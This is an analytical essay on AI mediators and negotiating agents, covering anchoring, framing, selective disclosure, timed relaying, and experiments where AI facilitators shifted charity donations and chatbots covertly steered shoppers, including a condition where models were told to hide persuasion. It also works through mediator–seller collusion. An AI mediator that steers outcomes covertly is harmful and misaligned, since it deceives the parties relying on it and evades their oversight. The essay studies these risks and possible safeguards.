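AI agents that negotiate for people also give too much weight to what comes first. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, businesses that answered an AI shopper first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones, and some models took the first proposal every time in certain conditions. Those models are now old, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found that AI shopping agents had a strong bias toward the first option. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a simulated market drew the other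 side's opening offers closer to it, even though that side had no need to match it.

A party's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether it was steered into a worse deal. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) had pairs of AI agents bargain over prices, with the seller sometimes opening unusually high. The agreed price rose when the seller did so, yet in 32 of 50 cases the AI buyer was more satisfied than without the high opening. Perhaps the buyer counted a large discount from an inflated price as a success. People in the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled tended to be less satisfied after a high opening, so dissatisfaction may be a more useful sign in humans.

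### Framing: which split and which issue

Later in a negotiation, the mediator can choose which comparison to draw. Say the seller opened at 120 and has come down to 90, while the buyer opened at 60 and has come up to 70. The mediator can tell both sides that they are only 20 apart and suggest splitting the difference, which gives 80. Or it can tell the buyer that the seller has moved 30 and he has moved only 10. If he matches the seller's concession, he pays 90. Both descriptions are accurate, and people use splitting the difference and matching concessions as standards of fairness. But matching concessions also rewards the seller for opening with an extreme demand.

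A mediator can have a similar effect by presenting one issue as the main one in a summary. Suppose the seller writes that the price is too low and that she needs the item out of her warehouse by the end of the month. Early collection is worth 10 to her and would cost the buyer 4. If the summary puts the date first, the buyer offers to collect early at a price of 80. The seller then gains 30 and the buyer 16. If the summary puts the price first and mentions the date in passing, the buyer may raise his offer to 85 without offering early collection. The seller then gains 25 and the buyer 15. Both are worse off than with the first summary, even though the second left nothing out and both accepted the deal.

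### Selective relay: "there is other interest"

A mediator can influence a party by leaving things out, even if the party reasons perfectly and knows that the mediator is trying to influence him. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed this with a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a case and must report the result honestly to a judge. The numbers in their example also work for a sale.

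A buyer is deciding whether to raise his offer. He will raise it only if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the seller has a strong rival bid. He knows from experience that there is a strong rival bid in 30% of sales. In the rest there is only weak interest, such as from someone who asked for photographs. Without more information, he never raises his offer. If the mediator always told him exactly how strong the competition was, he would raise it in 30% of sales.

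Now suppose the mediator follows a different policy. It says "there is other interest" whenever there is a strong bid, and also in three sevenths of the cases where the interest is weak. Otherwise it doesn't mention the subject. Over 100 sales this produces:

| | Strong rival bid | Weak interest only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator mentions other interest | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Mediator does not mention it | 0 | 40 | 40 |

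When the buyer hears the sentence, the chance of a strong bid is 30 in 60, or one half, so he raises his offer. He therefore raises it in 60% of sales instead of 30%. The sentence is true every time because somebody else was always interested.

The three sevenths comes from the buyer's threshold. If the mediator speaks in a fraction *q* of the weak cases, the buyer's estimate on hearing the sentence is

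0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

This is at least one half only if 0.7*q* is no more than 0.3, so *q* can be at most 3/7. If the mediator spoke more often than that, the buyer would stop reacting. When the buyer's initial estimate *p* is below the threshold *t* he needs, the best policy of this kind gets the raise with probability *p*/*t*. A buyer who needed to be 75% sure would raise his offer in only 40% of sales.

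The buyer gains nothing by listening to the mediator. If he ignored the mediator and never raised his offer, he would be right in the 70 sales without a strong bid. If he listens, he is right in the 30 sales with a strong bid and in the 40 where the mediator didn't mention other interest, which is also 70. With an honest mediator, he would be right in all 100.

### When the buyer does not know the policy

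Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the person receiving the message knows the sender's policy, and that the sender cannot conceal or distort a result afterwards. A buyer separated from the seller usually can't count on either. If he takes "other interest" to mean a strong bid, the mediator can say it in every sale and get him to raise his offer each time. If he assumes that mediators always say it, he never raises his offer, even in the 30 sales where he should.

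Buyers may also know that some mediators mention other interest only when there is a strong bid, while others mention it every time. If a buyer can't tell which kind he has, then by the same calculation he will react to the sentence as long as at least four sevenths of mediators, about 57%, are the careful kind. The others can then use the careful mediators' reputation to get buyers to raise their offers in every sale. If the careful share falls below four sevenths, buyers ignore the sentence from any mediator, even a careful one reporting a real bid.

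Theory is divided on whether this uncertainty hurts the sender. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one investigation but can secretly run more and reveal only the helpful results. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra investigations the sender can run, and the sender could gain from hiding some results, the sender always does worse than if it could commit fully. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives a condition under which a sender whose investigations are all private can do as well as one that commits fully. But in that model, any result the sender reveals comes with the design of the investigation that produced it. A mediator who shows the buyer a rival's written bid comes close to this, unlike one who only says "there is other interest."

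Real people are easier to influence than the buyers in these models. In theory, customers should assume the worst if a seller could prove a product's quality at no cost but chooses not to. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) reviews experiments in which people are not suspicious enough of what they haven't been told. A mediator who leaves out an awkward fact can expect many parties not to wonder about it.

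The 60% also depends on the mediator knowing whether the rival bid is strong. If it had only the seller's word, the seller would always say that the bid was strong, and a rational buyer would learn nothing. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) prove a general version of this in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*. When an informed party tries to influence someone who has only two options, such as raising an offer or not, a mediator who relies on the informed party's reports can't do better for either of them than direct conversation could. Such a mediator may still greatly benefit an outsider who cares about the result, who could be the company that operates an AI mediator. An AI mediator that can read the seller's files is in a stronger position because it can see the bids itself.

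### Timing: an offer that arrives after Friday

The seller's limit is still 60, and the item is still worth 100 to the buyer. But another dealer has offered the buyer an identical one for 75, and that offer expires on Friday. Until then the buyer won't pay the seller more than 75, so the bargaining range is 60 to 75 and its midpoint is 67.5. After Friday the range is 60 to 100 and the midpoint is 80.

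On Thursday the seller sends an offer to split the difference between the two limits. The buyer pays 67.5 if the mediator passes the offer on at once, but 80 if it passes on the same words on Monday. The delay moves 12.5 from the buyer to the seller without creating any value. The mediator applies the promised formula correctly to Monday's limits, so even someone who checked the price against both parties' limits that day would find nothing wrong.

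The mediator knows about Friday because the buyer told it in a private conversation meant to help him. It could use the seller's schedule against her in the same way. If she expects a rival bid of 90 on Monday, her limit will rise to 90 that day and the midpoint to 95, so a mediator that favours the buyer will hurry to close the deal at 80 this week.

Delay is risky for the mediator if the buyer can buy elsewhere. He gains 25 by taking the other dealer's offer of 75 and would gain 32.5 by buying from the seller at 67.5. Suppose he thinks he will end up with nothing if the better deal fails. He should then let the other offer lapse only if he is at least 77% sure of the better deal (25/32.5). A buyer who hears nothing will probably take the other offer, and the seller then loses the sale. To keep him waiting, the mediator has to say something encouraging, such as that the seller is taking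 the buyer's position seriously, which may well be true.

Slow bargaining can also reduce the gain from a deal when there is no deadline. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers. In the main experiments, every extra round reduced the value of a deal. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost 21–34% of the attainable gain to the delay. Instructions about how patient each side should be explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides divided the gain. No mediator was involved, but one that controls the pace of messages can increase the losses from waiting for whichever side is least able to bear them.

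### Why a good mediator filters and waits

The same powers also make mediators useful. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) worked out how much a neutral mediator can improve communication between two parties who don't fully trust each other, in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*. In their model, one party knows a number *θ*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The other party chooses an action *y* and wants it to match *θ*, so its loss is (*y* − *θ*)². The informed party wants the action to be a little higher, at *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its *bias*. For example, the informed party could be a regional manager who knows local conditions and always wants a somewhat larger budget than headquarters would choose.

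The manager has a reason to exaggerate, and headquarters knows it. With a bias of 1/4, a single message from the manager tells headquarters nothing, as Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. Headquarters can only choose the middle value, 1/2, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Goltsman and colleagues prove that with the best possible mediator the loss is

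*b*(1 − *b*)/3 = (1/4 × 3/4)/3 = 1/16

or about 0.063, a quarter less. The manager's expected loss falls by the same amount.

When the bias is 1/4, in one version of the best procedure, the mediator recommends 1/4 if the manager reports a number below 1/6. If the report is higher, the mediator recommends 7/12 with 90% probability and 1/4 with 10% probability. Headquarters sees only the recommendation, not the manager's report. It does best to follow the recommendation, because each one equals the average value of *θ* in the cases where the mediator makes it.

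The randomness gives the manager a reason to report honestly. If the mediator recommended the low action only after low reports, headquarters would know that *θ* was below 1/6 and choose about 0.08, and a manager with a low number would exaggerate to avoid that. Because some high reports also lead to the low recommendation, headquarters responds to it with 1/4. That is close enough to what a manager with a low number wants that he no longer gains by lying. The mediator makes each message less precise, but headquarters learns more overall because the manager reports truthfully.

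Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator who merely relayed or censored messages would add nothing in this model, because the manager could do that without help. Nor does a mediator always improve on direct talk. Several rounds of conversation can achieve more than a single message, and when the bias is 1/8 or less, they can do as well as the best mediator. When the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2, no fixed number of rounds matches the best mediator, and above 1/2 even a mediator can't help. When both parties have secrets, censoring can also be useful, because only the mediator knows both sides' secrets and can use them to decide what to hold back.

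In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) model two countries that may go to war over a shared resource, each unsure how strong the other is. They find that a mediator who can only make recommendations can do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement, by carefully choosing how much each side learns from those recommendations.

A mediator may also have good reason to control when the parties learn information. In *Shuttle diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) consider parties who don't yet know what a deal is worth to them, as litigants often don't. In their example, the item's value to each side is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the mediator sets a price of 50. The mediator then privately helps each side rule out 0 and 100, then 1 and 99, and so on inward. Whoever discovers their own value first stops the process and decides whether to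 trade. If the buyer finds that the item is worth 90 to him, the seller's value must lie between 10 and 90, so they should trade. A buyer who hasn't found his value expects it to be 50 on average, the same as the price, so he gains nothing by stopping early. The item always goes to whoever values it more. No procedure that gives the parties all their information at once, followed by a single chance to trade, can guarantee this.

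### What filtering cannot do

These results assume a mediator who wants what is best for the parties and is bound to its procedure. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022) give the mediator aims of its own. The sender chooses how to inform the mediator, which then decides what to pass on to the receiver and what to conceal. A single mediator of this kind can leave the sender worse off than if it informed the receiver directly, but never better off, because the sender could have done any useful filtering itself.

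Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, examine a mediator who shares the sender's aims and is bound to a known policy, but can't check whether the sender's reports are true. They prove that this mediator does worse than one who sees the truth, unless the sender could have done equally well by talking directly.

In their example, a seller on an online platform offers a laptop that suits either designers or gamers, and only the seller knows which. Two designers and one gamer are potential customers, and each will buy if they think there is at least a one-third chance that the laptop suits them. At first, they all think there is a 20% chance that it suits gamers. If the seller talks to them directly, nothing the seller says is credible enough to change the result, and only the two designers buy. If the platform could verify the laptop's type, the best policy would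 produce 2.6 sales on average. When the platform has to rely on the seller's reports, the best policy produces about 2.33.

To reach even 2.33, the platform must sometimes send a message that hurts the seller. About one time in 15, it announces that the laptop is definitely for gamers, and only one customer buys. Without that risk, the seller would always make whichever report led to more sales, and customers would stop believing the platform. So if the other side knows the mediator's policy, a mediator who passes on only what helps one side will eventually be unable to help that side.

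### Why word-for-word relay is not neutral

Requiring the mediator to pass on everything exactly as it was said makes sense for formal offers and acceptances, but it fails as a general standard of neutrality. The rule would prevent misleading summaries and vague remarks about other interest, and it is easier to check than a promise to filter fairly.

In the Friday example, the mediator relayed the late offer word for word, as it did the opening figures of 95 and 65. A verbatim mediator still chooses the order and timing of messages unless another rule fixes them. If messages go out as they arrive, whoever writes first and demands most has the advantage. Verbatim relay would also end the candour that private talks allow, since a buyer who confided that he could pay 100 would soon hear from the seller that the price is 99. In the model of Goltsman and colleagues, with a bias of 1/4 and only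 one message from the manager, headquarters' expected loss would return to 1/12.

The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, as quoted by Gottardi and Mezzetti, define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". This definition concerns the mediator's conduct and does not require repeating messages exactly. A workable version for software would apply to the mediator's policy. The mediator would fix its rules for passing on information before it hears from either side, tell both parties the rules, and apply the same rules if the parties swap places. Corrao and Dai similarly interpret their mediator as an algorithm or an institutional procedure fixed in advance. Each party should also expect to do better under the rules than by talking directly.

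That last condition separates useful filtering from steering. The random recommendations in Goltsman and colleagues' model meet it because they reduce both sides' losses. Mentioning other interest in three sevenths of weak cases fails it, even if the mediator announces the policy, because the buyer is right in 70% of sales with or without it. A mediator that verified rival bids and mentioned only the strong ones would meet the condition, because the buyer would be right every time and the seller would get a raise in 30% of sales, whereas her own unsupported claim would get her none.

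The other examples need specific rules. The mediator could reveal both opening figures together, or toss a coin to decide who goes first. It could pass on every offer within an hour, and always before any deadline the recipient has mentioned. It could choose its method for splitting a difference before it knows the numbers.

Emphasis is harder to put into a rule, because no one can list in advance every way to summarise a letter. Each party could instead approve the summary of its own position before the mediator sends it. Parties using the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator check its summaries of their claims in a similar way. A seller who needed her warehouse cleared would probably notice that the date had moved to the last line, but she would not see what else the mediator told the buyer.

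## Do AI mediators steer outcomes in practice, and do people notice?

Researchers can test for steering by giving some groups an AI and others none, then comparing what the groups decide. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment, which Google DeepMind ran with real money in November 2025. The AI was a *facilitator* that joined a group's discussion and tried to help it along, rather than carrying messages between people kept apart.

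### Dividing $7,200 among charities

The 879 participants were strangers who met online in groups of three. In each of three rounds, a group saw three charities from a list of nine. Every member privately divided a budget among the three charities, discussed the choice with the others for five minutes in a text chat, and then divided the budget again. Groups whose members' final divisions were more alike had more influence over where $7,200 in real donations went.

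In the first study, with 204 people, each group had a different model in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini, all small, fast models from 2025. Each model received the same one-sentence instruction to help the group move toward an exact split. In the second study, with 675 people, each group had Gemini in two rounds and no facilitator in the other. Gemini's instructions in one of its rounds were to summarise the discussion. In its other round, they were to step in only when it saw one of six problems, such as a quiet member or an agreement that nobody had justified. Both sets of instructions described the facilitator as neutral and prohibited it from introducing ideas.

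Parisi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether facilitation helped people agree. On a scale from 0 to 100, discussion raised agreement by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotting version. These differences could easily be due to chance. Facilitation had little room to raise agreement further, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended at 100.

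However, the groups divided the money differently. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less of the budget with the summariser than without a facilitator, and 5.5 points less with the problem-spotting version. If the facilitators had made no difference, gaps that large would appear less than once in a thousand tries. Nobody had told Gemini to disfavour this charity. Anyone who checked only whether the groups agreed would have missed the shift.

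Groups with Gemini in the first study also gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without an AI did. This comparison is weaker because every round of the first study had a facilitator, so the groups without one must come from the second study, which recruited different people.

### How a neutral summary could move money

Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators shifted allocations by repeating splits that participants had proposed. The facilitators restated unusual proposals that might otherwise have faded from the discussion, presenting them as specific numbers in a neutral voice. The shifts were larger for charities on which human groups already varied more, where an extra push would have the most effect.

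In one group with Gemini, a member wanted to give two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change. Gemini repeated the 50/50/0 split as a proposal and asked the members to confirm it one by one. It also asked twice whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans. Nobody did, and the group agreed to give the orphans' charity nothing.

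In another transcript, GPT-5 mini made a plain mistake while averaging the members' proposals as they changed. One member, who had earlier picked an option with a different order of numbers, wanted 20% for the rainforest charity and 40% for aid to Sudan, but the model swapped the two figures. Its last proposal was therefore 21% for the rainforest, 34% for children and 45% for Sudan, instead of the correct averages of 14%, 34% and 52%. The model showed its calculation, so anyone in the chat could have corrected it, although time ran out four seconds later. If the three members had been in separate conversations with the model, only the model would have had all the numbers.

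Repetition explains how a facilitator can amplify a proposal, but not why the shifts for one charity would all go the same way. If some people want to give a charity far more than average and others far less, repeating their proposals should raise its share about as often as it lowers it. Perhaps the Global Fund for Women lost share consistently because the unusual proposals for it were mostly low. In one group without a facilitator, a member who found the fund's purpose too vague wanted to give it nothing, and the group settled on 20%. A facilitator that kept repeating the zero might have produced a lower figure, but this is a guess. Repetition also doesn't easily explain why the larger shift came from the problem-spotting facilitator, which mostly asked questions, rather than from the summariser.

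The statistics also call for caution because Parisi and colleagues had not planned the steering analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons, so about one would pass the usual one-in-20 test by luck. The two results for the Global Fund for Women pass a much stricter test, so luck is an unlikely explanation for them. But if the test counted individuals instead of groups, it overstated the evidence, because people who have just agreed on a split are not independent of each other.

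### People liked the facilitator

When asked which of their three rounds they preferred, participants in the second study chose those with an AI facilitator more often than chance would predict. Among those who liked the summariser, 141 mentioned its recaps and 90 said that it included everyone. But in the chat records, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and groups averaged 14 messages per round with a facilitator and 15 without.

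Participants chose the facilitated rounds when they compared all three, but the ratings they gave after each round were about the same with or without a facilitator. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in both cases, and the average for feeling heard was 4.4 with a facilitator and 4.5 without. Parisi and colleagues warn that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator influenced them most, but these ratings don't show that pattern.

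The surveys had no question about whether the facilitator had favoured a charity, so we don't know how many people noticed. The complaints participants volunteered were mostly about interruptions and long messages. In the first study, Gemini wrote about 539 words per round, while the three people in the chat together wrote 116. Even so, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude, which wrote less than half as much.

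### Shoppers who were steered on purpose

The best evidence on what people notice comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

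Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of these three versions warned participants and labelled the sponsored books. In another, the model also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

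| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. When the chatbot persuaded without a warning or an instruction to hide the persuasion, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

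Some people suspect bias even when there is little to see. About 10% of participants reported bias in the chatbot that put sponsored books at the top of the list but described them neutrally. This is an estimate from the chatbot's detection score, which is roughly the share of people who reported bias multiplied by their accuracy (37.6%). The chatbot that hid its persuasion doubled sales of sponsored books compared with chance, yet only slightly more participants (14.6%) reported bias. A mediation service that waits for parties to complain would have trouble telling the two situations apart.

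The warning and the labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people read the word "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and didn't doubt the chatbot's arguments for it. Disclosure may therefore be a weak remedy. A buyer who knows that the mediator earns a commission may still find its reasons for a higher price convincing.

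### Steering by saying less

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. The models praised nearly every sponsored book enthusiastically, but the amount of praise did not predict whether a conversation ended with a sponsored choice. The models' caveats and warnings about other books did predict it, as did their brief, flat descriptions of those books. The models rarely fabricated information outright.

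These are associations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. A model may have responded differently to shoppers who were already leaning toward a sponsored book. If the pattern is causal, though, the most effective methods are also the hardest to object to. A mediator steering toward a price of 90 could relay the buyer's offer of 75 with several accurate doubts about it and little else. The seller would see no lie and have no fuller version to compare the message with.

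Participants didn't seem to regret their choices. After choosing, they could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers told them about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. So complaints or regret would not have revealed the steering.

In an earlier shopping experiment, however, most participants noticed when an AI assistant steered them toward one of two products, though 39% did not (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). The paper estimated that 36% would have chosen the other product if the assistant had steered them toward it. One-sided advice may be easier to spot with only two products than with a long list of books. The purchase was also hypothetical.

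A bad choice of book costs little. Someone selling a house would probably question the advice more carefully and might pay a lawyer to check it. On the other hand, the sponsored books were chosen at random, while a mediator that knows both sides' interests could pick the outcome it wants from among those both sides would easily accept.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a much weaker effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point,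 compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because people outside the lab can't be forced to sit through a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that studies find AI extremely persuasive but there is no evidence of this in the real world.

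Mediation lacks the features that kept the effect small. Few people regularly discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the chatbot had few chances to make its covert arguments. The parties to a mediation talk to the mediator almost entirely about the deal. They have opinions about their own needs but often know very little about the other side. Convincing a buyer who has no other information that the seller won't go below 80 is easier than changing someone's mind about a policy. The eight-week result is therefore reassuring about everyday chatbots, but it is weak evidence that a sole mediator would have as little influence.

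When an AI has someone's full attention, it can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with championship debaters, professional canvassers and other skilled people across 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and in the last experiment it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

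This suggests limiting how much and how fast a mediator writes. Such a limit would reduce the pressure of a long stream of arguments but wouldn't remove every tilt. For example, the facilitator that moved 5.5 points away from the Global Fund for Women wrote only about 120 words per round.

### Where AI facilitation helps

The evidence in favour of AI facilitation is also substantial. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with a correct answer. Each member knew some facts about the three candidates that the whole group had, and a few that no one else had. The researchers arranged the facts so that each member's set pointed to a different candidate, and a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew.

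GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging favourite. It didn't know which candidate was best. With GPT-5, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it.

The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The private version somewhat resembles a caucus, but the members still shared a chat where they could check anything the AI had told them. When the model addressed the whole group, members brought out more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without an AI. Writing to members privately didn't clearly increase that number, but they spent less time repeating what everyone already knew.

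Some of the gain may come from agreement alone. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate, right or wrong, and Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if it was unanimous. An AI that encouraged agreement would have raised the score even among groups already leaning toward the right candidate. More agreement is still a benefit in a hiring committee, but it would be a doubtful benefit in a negotiation, where a party can be too willing to agree.

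The experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* is closer to mediation. Each of 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with refunds, bad reviews and apologies at stake. GPT-4o played the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

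Sellers' negative emotion, which another language model rated from their words on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator's messages. It did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages. Someone walked away in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator, but these differences could be due to chance, since the study had 50 to 59 disputes of each kind.

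The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its chances to speak, compared with 7% for the humans, and each of its suggestions was a choice among several possible deals. The experiment measured how many points the buyer and seller won, but did not test whether the AI favoured one of them. Sellers made extra gains with the AI when there was more room for useful trades. Buyers may have too, but the evidence for them is weaker. A fair mediator and one with a slight preference for sellers could both have produced these results.

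A mediator can steer agreements and still produce good average results. For example, it could raise the two sides' total gain from 20 to 40 and give 30 to the side it prefers. The other side would get 10, the same as half of 20, and would have no reason to complain about the AI.

### Do models have preferences, and do they act on them?

An AI mediator can only tilt agreements consistently toward its own preferences if those preferences are stable. Political opinions are one place to test for stability, because researchers can ask models the same questions many times. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models answer survey questions and vote on bills from Congress and cases from the Supreme Court. They use "ideology" to mean a stable pattern in a model's answers and make no claim about what a model believes.

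The models' survey answers usually changed little when a question was reworded or the instruction to pretend to be a voter was dropped. All the models leaned Democratic overall, though many took conservative positions on particular issues. Their votes on bills and court cases, where it is often unclear which answer is liberal, were split between the two parties. A model may therefore lean clearly on one kind of question and have no detectable lean on another, so a political survey would be a poor way to predict how a mediator will divide a warehouse lease.

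Much of the political lean seems to come from the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. The models were mostly near the political centre before it, and all three were close to strong Democrats afterwards. This training rewards answers that people prefer, so the shift could have happened without anyone intending it.

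They then tested whether the lean affects people. 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. The researchers chose models that leaned clearly one way on the topic. They told some to argue for that side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

The models had leanings, but in ordinary conversation these had no detectable effect on users. Users moved 0.2 percentage points away from the model's side, and the study was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Instructing the models to argue a side increased the effect by 10.6 points.

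*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found a different result in spoken conversations. People rated an issue on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). A voice model told to argue for "not far enough" moved ratings by 0.96 in that direction, and one told to argue for "too far" moved them by 0.38 the other way. A model with no instruction to take a side still moved ratings by 0.37 toward "not far enough", about as large a shift as the one produced by the model arguing for "too far".

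The two studies differ in topic, length and medium, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that an uninstructed model sometimes shifts opinions but often doesn't, and that each case needs to be tested.

A mediator's leanings could also matter more than these experiments suggest, because in both, a model could affect the result only by changing someone's mind. A mediator that drafts the terms or decides which offer to mention first can affect the result directly. If a model tends to consider early payment fairer than instalments, early payment will appear in its draft, and the parties may accept it without discussing it.

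### Tilts and aims

The charity experiment gives reasonable evidence of unintended bias, and the shopping experiment gives strong evidence that models can steer when told to. Neither shows an AI pursuing an aim of its own. A mediator with an aim would keep pushing toward the same result and would change its methods when the old ones stopped working. A habit of repeating extreme proposals could lead to the same outcome in one group, but it would push groups toward a charity or away from it depending on who spoke.

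When Salvi and colleagues told their models to hide their persuasion, the models mostly stopped giving other books such noticeably flat descriptions. But they kept many of their caveats and still sold twice as many sponsored books as chance would predict. The researchers had instructed the models to promote the sponsored books, and a mediation company could write similar instructions.

None of these experiments put an AI between two parties who couldn't talk to each other. In the charity, hiring and dispute experiments, everyone shared a chat. The shoppers were closer to being separated parties, because they dealt with the AI alone and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. But there was no second person whose offers the AI could hold back or reword. The shoppers could also see that other books were on the list, whereas a buyer using a mediator can't see an offer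 that the mediator never passed on.

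## What changes when the mediator sides with one party?

A party who gains from steering may not know about it. The seller who got 90 instead of 80 did not know that the mediator had broken its rule, so she could have answered honestly if the buyer had asked what she had told the mediator. But a seller working with the mediator has a reason to lie.

### A tip to the seller

The buyer has told the mediator in confidence that he can pay 100, and the mediator tells the seller. She turns down 80 and then 90, and holds out for 99. The buyer accepts because a gain of 1 is better than nothing, while the seller gains 39. As far as he can tell, she is just a tough bargainer. She really made every demand he received, and the mediator may have passed each one on promptly and word for word. The only improper message went to the seller, who has good reason to keep quiet about it.

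Collusion also widens the range of safe prices under the split-the-difference rule. A mediator acting alone had to stop at 90, because the seller could not have explained a higher price. When the seller is in on the scheme, only the buyer needs an explanation, and he can explain 99 by assuming that her limit is 98. The mediator can therefore go almost to the buyer's own limit. Knowing the highest limit that such a seller could plausibly have would protect the buyer. If it were 85, he would know that an honest price could not exceed 92.5.

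Comparing notes with the seller no longer works either. Splitting the difference has an auditability index of 2, so the buyer needs the seller's help to prove a breach. If he asks for her limit, she can say 98, and the price of 99 will look correct. A sealed record of what she first told the mediator would help only if she sealed it before the tip, because afterward she would seal 98. The buyer would need evidence that neither the seller nor the mediator controls, such as testimony from an employee who knew she would have taken 60.

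### Side deals between a supervisor and a worker

The economic theory of such arrangements started with workplaces. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers an employer who can't see how well a worker does the job and hires a supervisor to check. In one example, the supervisor inspects a sample of the worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If the employer can see all the payments among the three, honest reports cost the employer little, because a supervisor on a fixed wage gains nothing by lying. The employer can then pay the worker less when the supervisor finds more faults.

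Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the supervisor. If the supervisor underreports faults, the worker earns more, and the two can share the extra pay. Whatever pay scheme the employer chooses, the worker and supervisor do best by sending the report that earns them the most money together. In this example the report becomes worthless, and the employer would be better off without a supervisor.

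The buyer depends on the mediator much as the employer depends on the supervisor, but lacks one of the employer's remedies. Tirole points out that an employer who can see a result reflecting the quality of the work can tie the supervisor's pay to it. The result the buyer sees is the price, and a mediator that earned more from low prices would favour the buyer instead of the seller.

According to Tirole, hidden rewards are usually not money, and long relationships make them easier to enforce. In mediation, the reward could be future business. An insurer that sends a mediation company 500 cases a year doesn't need to offer a bribe if the company wants the next 500, while the claimant will probably use the company only once. Tirole suggests that the danger of such coalitions helps explain why organisations use outside consultants, move civil servants between posts and prefer impersonal rules.

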